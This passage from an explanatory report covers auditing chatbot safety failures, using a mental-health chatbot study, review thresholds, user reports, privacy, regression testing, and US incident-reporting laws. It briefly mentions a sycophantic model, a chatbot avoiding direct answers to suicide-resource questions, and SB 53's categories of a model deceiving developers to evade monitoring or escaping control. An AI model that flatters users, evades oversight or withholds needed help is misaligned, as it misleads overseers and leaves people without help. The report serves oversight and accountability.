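GPT-5.2's 42.7% and Ash's three failures in 20,000 conversations are not comparable, because GPT-5.2 was answering deliberately difficult prompts without filters or system instructions, while Ash was a complete product in ordinary use. The study included no audit of live conversations with the general-purpose models.

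Ash's two results aren't comparable with each other either, because the benchmark counted harmful content, including advice on drugs and dieting, while the audit counted missing crisis resources. The benchmark supports the narrower conclusion that Ash's model gave fewer harmful answers to these 30 prompts than the other models did, although DeepSeek V3 did better on the drug prompts before the sentence was added.

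Every model scored close to 100% on two other benchmarks, so those benchmarks could not separate the models. A fourth measured how directly models answered 30 questions about suicide, and Ash was the least direct overall, which can be a fault. For example, when asked for the best online resources for someone having suicidal thoughts, Ash answered directly only 25% of the time, compared with 74% to 100% for the others. Stamatis and colleagues acknowledge that this indirectness could reflect either good judgement or indiscriminate avoidance.

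### How much expert time a threshold takes

In September, the psychologists reviewed every conversation that the judge flagged in at least one of four runs, and they read about six conversations for each case they confirmed. They couldn't keep up, so in December the researchers began requiring three flags. After that, the psychologists read about two conversations for each confirmed case.

The stricter rule probably missed few failures. In September, 318 conversations received only one or two flags, and none turned out to be a failure. By the rule of three, the failure rate in that group could still be as high as about 0.9%.

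Suppose two psychologists each spend ten minutes reading every flagged conversation. Reviewing the flags from the September rule would then take 92 hours per 10,000 conversations, and reviewing those from the December rule would take 23. At the December rate, a chatbot with a million conversations a day would require about 2,300 hours of review for each day's conversations. A general-purpose chatbot would probably produce fewer such flags, but its auditors also have to look for wrong doses and missed deadlines.

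A large company therefore has to sample the flagged conversations too. It might have experts read every conversation that suggests immediate danger and a random 2% of the rest, then count each failure in the 2% sample as 50 failures. It should also keep reading a few conversations just below the threshold, since a new model or a new kind of user could make that group more dangerous.

### What user reports can add

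Users can report failures that neither the judge nor the auditors were checking for, and they know things that aren't in the conversation, such as what a doctor later told them. But people report only the failures they notice, so the number of reports is a poor measure of the number of failures.

Suppose users report 1 in 20 insults but only 1 in 10,000 wrong court deadlines. A hundred reports of insults would then represent 2,000 insults, and a single report of a wrong deadline would represent 10,000 wrong deadlines. A company that ranked problems by number of complaints would work on the insults first.

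Users may even praise a failure. The person Ash calmed without offering a crisis line left positive feedback saying "the urge went away". That may be a good outcome, but a company that relied on ratings would have counted the conversation as a plain success. The sycophantic version of GPT-4o also got good ratings from users.

A single report of serious harm should be enough to start an investigation. For milder problems, the company can compare the number of reports with the usual number for that subject and model version, since a sudden rise may indicate a software fault. It should also accept reports from relatives, doctors and debt advisers, who may be the first to realise an answer was wrong.

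### Privacy limits on review

Auditors read some of the most private things people write. The company should ask for consent, remove names and contact details, limit who can read the conversations and record each time someone opens one. If it removes too much, the audit stops working, because an auditor can't judge a dose without the patient's age or notice a missed deadline without the date on the court letter.

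Removing identities also prevents reviewers from contacting a user in danger. In the Ash study, a psychologist who found such a user could not have known who it was, and the conversation might already have been months old. A company therefore needs a separate system that responds to immediate danger while the user is still in the conversation.

People who refuse to share their conversations may have different problems from those who agree. A company can run an automated judge on both groups' conversations and keep only the totals, if its privacy terms allow. If the judge flagged 1% of conversations in the consenting group and 3% in the other, the company would know that its expert-reviewed sample does not represent all users, without anyone reading the conversations people declined to share.

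### From one failure to a permanent test

Suppose an audit finds that the chatbot told a user with black stools to wait until Monday. If the company can still reach that user, it should first tell them to get medical help immediately. It then has to stop other users from getting the same answer. It can show a fixed message in reply to similar questions, change the system instructions or bring back an earlier model. A fixed message replaces good answers too, so it should be temporary.

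Before changing anything, engineers should save the full conversation, the system instructions, the model version, the temperature, the filter scores and thresholds, the time, and the server that handled the request. Without these records, they may never find out why the answer got through.

Engineers can then give the saved conversation to the same model 1,000 times. If 20 of the new answers tell the user to wait, the elicitation probability is about 2%. If none do, the failure may be rarer than 3 in 1,000, or it may depend on a condition the test did not recreate, such as a heavily loaded server. Engineers can also reword the user's message to check whether other phrasings cause the same failure.

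The next task is to find which layer of the product failed. Engineers can do this by changing one layer at a time.

| What the tests show | Likely fault |
|---|---|
| Bad answers appear on every server, with or without the system instructions | the model |
| Bad answers appear only with the system instructions | the instructions |
| Bad answers appear only on one type of server | the serving software |
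| Bad answers appear only when the software cuts off earlier messages | the limit on conversation length |
| The filter gives the saved answer a low score | the filter's training or categories |
| The filter gives the saved answer a high score, but the user saw it anyway | a filter outage or a display fault |

More than one layer may need repair. If the model gave bad advice and the filter passed it, retraining only the model leaves a filter that could pass similar advice from the next model.

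After the repair, the engineers need enough new answers to show that it worked. If the failure rate was 2% before, 150 clean answers rule out only rates above 2%, so the rate may not have changed, while 1,500 rule out rates above 0.2%. The engineers should also ask about harmless cases, such as dark stools in someone who takes iron tablets, to check that the chatbot doesn't now send people to hospital unnecessarily.

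The case then becomes a permanent test for every new model. It should include several wordings, and testers should ask each one many times. If a wording fails 2% of the time, asking it once will miss the failure 98% of the time. The company should keep some of the wordings out of the training data, because a model trained on all of them could learn the right answers to those wordings and still fail on others.

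Finally, the company has to tell the people affected. If 5,000 users asked a similar question while the fault was present, about 100 of them may have received the bad advice. A judge can search past conversations to find them, with people checking the results. The message should explain what was wrong and what to do now. The notification on the user's phone should not mention the subject, because a partner or parent might see it. If the company no longer has the conversations or can't identify the users, it can publish a notice instead.

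### Which failures a company must report

As of December 2026, the most relevant US state laws are in California and New York, and none of them generally requires a company to report an individual harmful answer to the state.

| Law | When it applies | What the company must report | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 243 | in force, with annual reports from July 2027 | number of crisis referrals, and safety protocols | Office of Suicide Prevention |
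| California SB 1119 (Adam's Law) | mostly from July 2027 | a child's death or serious self-harm linked to the chatbot, and some imminent threats | a parent |
| California SB 53 | in force | a "critical safety incident", within 15 days | Office of Emergency Services |
| New York RAISE Act | from January 2027 | a "critical safety incident", within 72 hours | Department of Financial Services |

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) covers "companion chatbots", which it defines as systems that give human-like responses, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over several conversations. It excludes bots used only for purposes such as customer service or technical help. Mondaq's *California Companion Chatbot Law Now In Effect* (2026) warns that the line between a companion and a purely functional chatbot may not always be clear. A general-purpose chatbot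 that remembers its users and talks with them about loneliness could well count as a companion.

Since 1 January 2026, companies covered by this law have needed a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, and they must publish its details. The annual report will include the number of crisis referrals in the previous calendar year, so a company that files in 2027 needs its count for 2026. The report will not include failures. In Ash's case, it would count the conversations in which the chatbot referred users to a crisis line, but not the three in which it didn't. The law does not address wrong medical, legal or financial advice. A person injured by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

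Adam's Law adds duties towards children, according to GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026). If a company finds a credible and imminent threat that a child will attempt suicide or self-harm, it must connect the child directly to a crisis line, notify a parent whose account is linked (unless that could seriously endanger the child), or do both. If it learns that a child has died or seriously self-harmed because of conversations with the chatbot, it must notify a parent where practicable and keep the relevant conversations for at least three years.

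The law also requires companies that let children use their chatbots to provide a way for outsiders to report incidents to them directly. The state attorney general must set up a separate complaints system by 2028. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but most of its requirements start on 1 July, according to National Law Review's *California Enacts Companion Chatbot Child Safety Requirements*. In January, it also removes SB 243's existing protections for known minors, such as reminders every three hours to take a break. That appears to leave a six-month gap before the main replacements start.

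Independent child safety audits come even later. The first audits of existing chatbots are due by 2029, but companies with annual revenue below $500 million are exempt until 2032. The public will get only a high-level summary of each audit.

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act deal with far larger dangers. The text of SB 53 in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) lists four kinds of critical safety incident:

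- someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a model's learned parameters, and this results in death or injury
- a "catastrophic risk" causes harm
- developers lose control of a model, and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that clearly increases catastrophic risk

Under SB 53, a risk is catastrophic only if a single incident threatens to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The model must also give expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carry out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escape the control of its developer or user. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* omits serious injuries when it describes the threshold as fifty deaths or a billion dollars.

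An answer that tells one person to ignore internal bleeding meets neither condition, even if that person dies. A fault that gave 100 people dangerous doses would pass the injury threshold but would not involve any of the three kinds of conduct. The loss-of-control category has no minimum number of victims, and SB 53 does not define the term. It more naturally describes a model that its developer can no longer stop or direct, though a lawyer might argue that a chatbot that encourages suicide is also out of control.

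The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses the same four categories, so it leaves out the same harmful answers. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a summary by the law firm Wiley, the act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Its 72-hour reporting deadline starts when the developer determines, or has good reason to believe, that an incident has happened. Both laws shorten the deadline to 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, and the report then goes to an appropriate authority such as the police.

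These two incident rules apply only to companies that train very large models, using more than $10^{26}$ computing operations. A small firm that builds a debt-advice chatbot on someone else's model has no duty under them. Other laws may still apply to the firm, for example if its chatbot leaks personal data or counts as a medical device.
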